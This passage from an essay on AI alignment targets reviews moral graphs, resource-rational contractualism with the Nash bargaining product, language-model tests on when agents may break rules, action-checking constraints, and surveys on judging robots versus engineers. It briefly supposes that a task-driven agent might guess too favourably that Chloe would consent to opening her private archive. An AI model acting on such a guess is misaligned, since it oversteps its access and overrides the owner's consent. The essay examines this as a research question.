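An interview of this kind might expose some confounds. Someone who says "never push anyone" would have to explain what the rule protects, and might end up talking about consent instead of force. But she might also abandon a sound principle because she can't explain it. The ranking may also introduce a bias, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants might have approved of the reverse story just as readily. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could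 sway people. Showing half the participants the reverse story would test for this.

To test whether the values apply beyond the question that prompted them, the researchers showed participants cards from all three questions. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. However, the software had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, so most were likely to seem relevant, which weakens the evidence that the values apply more broadly.

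The graph's main strengths are that a reviewer can trace each value back to the interviews it came from, and that 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they didn't know how closely a chatbot would follow it.

### Working out what people would agree to

A system could also learn a procedure for reaching moral decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions. Sydney Levine, who led the virtual bargaining experiments about Hank and his neighbour, wrote the paper with Franklin, Gabriel and others.

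To define the ideal, they use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Let Δuᵢ(x) be what person i gains from an arrangement x, compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement for N people is the one with the largest product

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

If Ruth knocks down Omar's shed, the two of them gain $18,000 in total. Suppose that each person's gain is the money they receive. If Omar keeps it all, Ruth's gain is zero and so is the product, which makes this arrangement no better than leaving the shed alone. If he gives her $1,000, the product is 17,000 × 1,000, or 17 million. An even split gives 9,000 × 9,000, or 81 million, the highest possible. The total gain is the same each time, but the product is larger when the money is split more evenly.

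The formula is for situations where everyone can benefit. It yields no answer in Switch or Footbridge, where one person dies so that five others can live.

Finding the ideal agreement usually takes more time and information than anyone has. The system therefore chooses a method m, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, which leads to some arrangement xₘ. It should pick the method with the highest value of

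E[Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

E means the average over the system's uncertainty about what people want. C measures the resources the method uses, including those for computation, storing rules and asking people for information.

Suppose, in invented units, that following a rule brings an expected benefit of 10 and takes 1 unit of effort, while simulating a negotiation brings 12 and takes 4. Subtracting effort from benefit leaves 9 for the rule and 8 for the negotiation, so the rule is better. If the benefits are ten times larger and the effort stays the same, the negotiation is better, by 116 to 99. An extra calculation is worthwhile when it improves the expected agreement by more than the effort it takes.

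As written, the formula's units change with the number of people. Multiplying two people's gains gives squared units and multiplying three people's gives cubed units, so converting computation into the same units takes a different rate for each group size. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as just one way to make the idea precise, and a version that used an average of the gains could avoid this problem.

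They arrange the possible methods by how the system reaches an agreement and by what the agreement covers:

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The system simulates an agreement | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly discusses a decision | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
| The weight of each person's welfare | A health body decides how to share out limited resources | Estimating how much weight people would think a decision gives their welfare | Stored weights, such as equal weight for all |
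| A rule for similar cases | A legislature negotiates a law | Universalization | Stored rules |

Negotiating over a single case comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort, and applying a stored rule takes the least. Levine and colleagues treat RLHF as using precedents. On this view, training on verdicts approximates the ideal with little effort, and works as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

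A system that takes a rule's purpose into account can also identify when the rule no longer applies. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban protects nobody. A system that treated the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement could recommend an exception.

This approach should filter out confounds that the people affected wouldn't care about. Omar has no reason to mind whether Ruth uses a sledgehammer or a remote button. But the system still has to learn what people want, and if it learns this from their verdicts, the confounds may reappear in its model of their wishes. The approach also has less authority than a real agreement, because Omar hasn't consented to anything.

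### Testing the procedure

Levine and colleagues tried the idea on four language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They refined their prompts on 130 stories about Hank, then used those prompts on 240 stories about AI agents. Newer models have since overtaken all four models.

In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In one, an agent needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, who is away on an urgent family trip and can't be reached. With the email, her team will share $1.2 million in bonuses and have secure jobs for two years. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule does serious harm for a small benefit. In one of these, an agent could open a colleague's confidential genetic data to save its director about 15 minutes.

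The models judged each case under four kinds of prompt:

- One asked only for a yes or no.
- One told the model to identify the most obvious rules and apply them.
- One told it to simulate a negotiation that would maximise mutual benefit.
- One told it to choose between rules and negotiation, depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

Every approach was nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, following rules did badly, while simulated negotiation stayed nearly perfect but required the most text. Models that could choose their approach mostly applied rules to the easy cases and more often negotiated in the hard ones, which gave them high accuracy with a moderate amount of text. Having this choice helped the smallest model most. Answering with only yes or no took little text and was reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

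The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. They defined correctness as mutual benefit, so the correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. The negotiation prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit, treat the result as the moral answer and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The prompt's high score shows the models could follow these instructions, but not that their answers were morally right. Someone who thinks only Chloe may open her archive would score zero on that case. Many of the people who rejected every offer in the earlier experiment with Hank would probably fail the hard cases.

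The stories also remove most of the uncertainty that makes such decisions difficult, because readers are told that the email isn't sensitive and that Chloe wants the project to succeed. A real agent would have to guess, and one trained to finish its tasks might guess too favourably. Researchers could check by asking people in Chloe's position whether they would have agreed.

The experiment also only partly tests the formula. The last prompt asked models to estimate costs, but it also told them to negotiate only if a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Models could succeed by following that instruction without weighing costs against benefits. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two methods, that their cases don't represent the situations agents usually meet, and that the amount of text is a rough measure of effort.

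### Verdicts with constraints

A developer can also combine targets, for instance by training a system on verdicts and adding her own limits. Some limits, such as setting the weight for personal force to zero, change what the system learns. Others restrict what it may do. For example, Levine and colleagues describe a separate program that checks an agent's proposed actions against a rule before the agent carries them out.

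A checker of this kind can't correct every error, because it can only block actions. If annotators are too tolerant of white lies, a rule against lying will stop the system from copying them. But people judge an act more harshly when it involves personal force, so a system that copies them will reject some acts that it should allow, and blocking more actions won't help. Someone also has to identify an error before imposing a limit to correct it.

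Combining targets can also make a system less predictable. Del Pinal and colleagues consider a developer who takes her training answers on cybercrime from the virtue constitution and those on misinformation from the deontological one, because each did best on that topic. Nobody could be sure which constitution would guide the model on bullying. The researchers suggest that models trained on human ratings may already be mixtures of this kind.

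The options compare as follows:

| Target | Confounds | New cases | Inspection | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The system copies them | Resemblance to old cases | Reviewers can read the verdicts, but not what the system learned from them | Annotators and the people who instruct them |
| Constitution | Mostly absent from the text, but can return when the model applies it | The model interprets general principles | Easy to read, hard to predict from | The company, or the public if it votes |
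| Moral graph | Interviews may expose some, and the stories may add others | The model matches the situation to a value | Reviewers can trace each value to interviews | The participants |
| Simulated agreement | Removed if the people affected wouldn't care about them | The system works out a new agreement | The written reasoning may not be what determined the answer | Consent that people would give, but haven't given |
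| Verdicts with constraints | Removed if someone identifies them and the constraint can correct them | Resemblance, within limits | Reviewers can read the constraints | Annotators and whoever sets the constraints |

### Do people want machines to follow human standards?

Judgements about Denise and Frank are judgements about human beings, and people may expect something else of a machine or of the engineers who build it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 US adults. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash and kill them unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. The participants, in four groups, read versions that differed in whom they had to judge:

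| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but their approval was lower when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie conclude that people judge more deontologically when human design is visible. A language model classed 27% of participants' written explanations as deontological in the group that judged the engineers, compared with 17% in the group that judged the robot alone.

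The evidence is strongest for the difference between the two descriptions of the robot. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 9 points on the first question and 10 on the second. A developer would care more about the comparison between the engineers and the repairman. They differed by about 8 points on both questions, but neither difference quite reached significance (p = 0.050 and 0.058).

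Every robot has a programmer, so the two descriptions of the robot arguably refer to the same situation. If they do, the drop in approval is an effect of wording, and developers have no reason to build it into a system. Chen and Xie suggest two other possible reasons for the drop. Engineers set a policy for all future accidents, whereas a repairman makes a single decision in an emergency. People may also object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all, which was the main theme of 12% of the explanations in the group that judged the programmed robot.

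Defenders of learning from judgements can reply that developers should ask about the kind of agent they are building, so if the system will be a programmed robot, they can ask what engineers may program it to do. Most people approved of diverting the train in all four versions, so a developer who follows the majority would reach the same decision with any of them. The effects of particular features might also stay the same if mentioning the engineers lowers every rating by the same amount.

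Chen and Xie used only one story, so they can't say whether the difference in how people judge humans and machines is the same across cases. Earlier research they cite suggests it isn't. People held humans and robots to similar norms when a harm was a side effect, but when the harm was a means, they were less willing to have a human make the sacrifice than a robot. A developer who based the weight of the means/side-effect distinction on judgements about human agents might therefore make it too large for a robot.

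She would also have to decide what to ask about the agent. In Chen and Xie's study, 89 people said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible. The participants read a story that didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data. People might react differently to a robot that had learned from the public's verdicts. Klingefjord and colleagues raise a similar problem with their interviews, since the values that suit a human therapist may not suit a chatbot in the same role.

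### Whose values should count?

Reasonable people will disagree even when asked the right question. Chen and Xie point out that basing a system on one ethical theory favours some people's commitments over others'. Measuring those commitments more accurately doesn't solve this. A ranking by 500 Americans has little authority over someone in Nigeria or China. A simulated negotiation isn't neutral either, because people who believe privacy is a right, not something to trade for a bonus, would reject a procedure that requires the system to ignore rights.

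One reply is that people may disagree less about values than their verdicts suggest. According to Kanwal and colleagues, two people with the same values can reach different verdicts because one considers more of the people affected while the other looks further ahead. More information or more powerful reasoning might then lead them to the same verdict. The argument is theoretical, and it fits the trolley cases poorly because everyone reads about the same six people and the same outcomes. In Rehren's meta-analysis, changing how much people could think made very little difference to such judgements.

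Klingefjord and colleagues also believe that many conflicts disappear once people describe what they care about in a particular situation. They had to leave a conflict unresolved only about 4% of the time. However, they counted one value as wiser than another if a majority of people said it was, so a large minority could have disagreed with any of these judgements.

A better reply is that people can accept a fair process without liking its result, much as voters accept laws they opposed. Gabriel's search for fair principles relies on this idea, and most participants thought the moral graph had treated their values fairly, which is encouraging. Their acceptance doesn't bind anyone who had no chance to take part, so a system for worldwide use would need a much broader process. A developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out the public's values, because her system will then act on her own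 values or on whatever it learned from its training text.

Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI might follow its user's values as long as it doesn't seriously harm other people or stop their AI agents from pursuing their goals. People with different religions or politics could then use the same system differently, and would need to agree only on the limits. That would settle many disputes about how to live, but not those about abortion, where people disagree about who counts as someone the system could harm.
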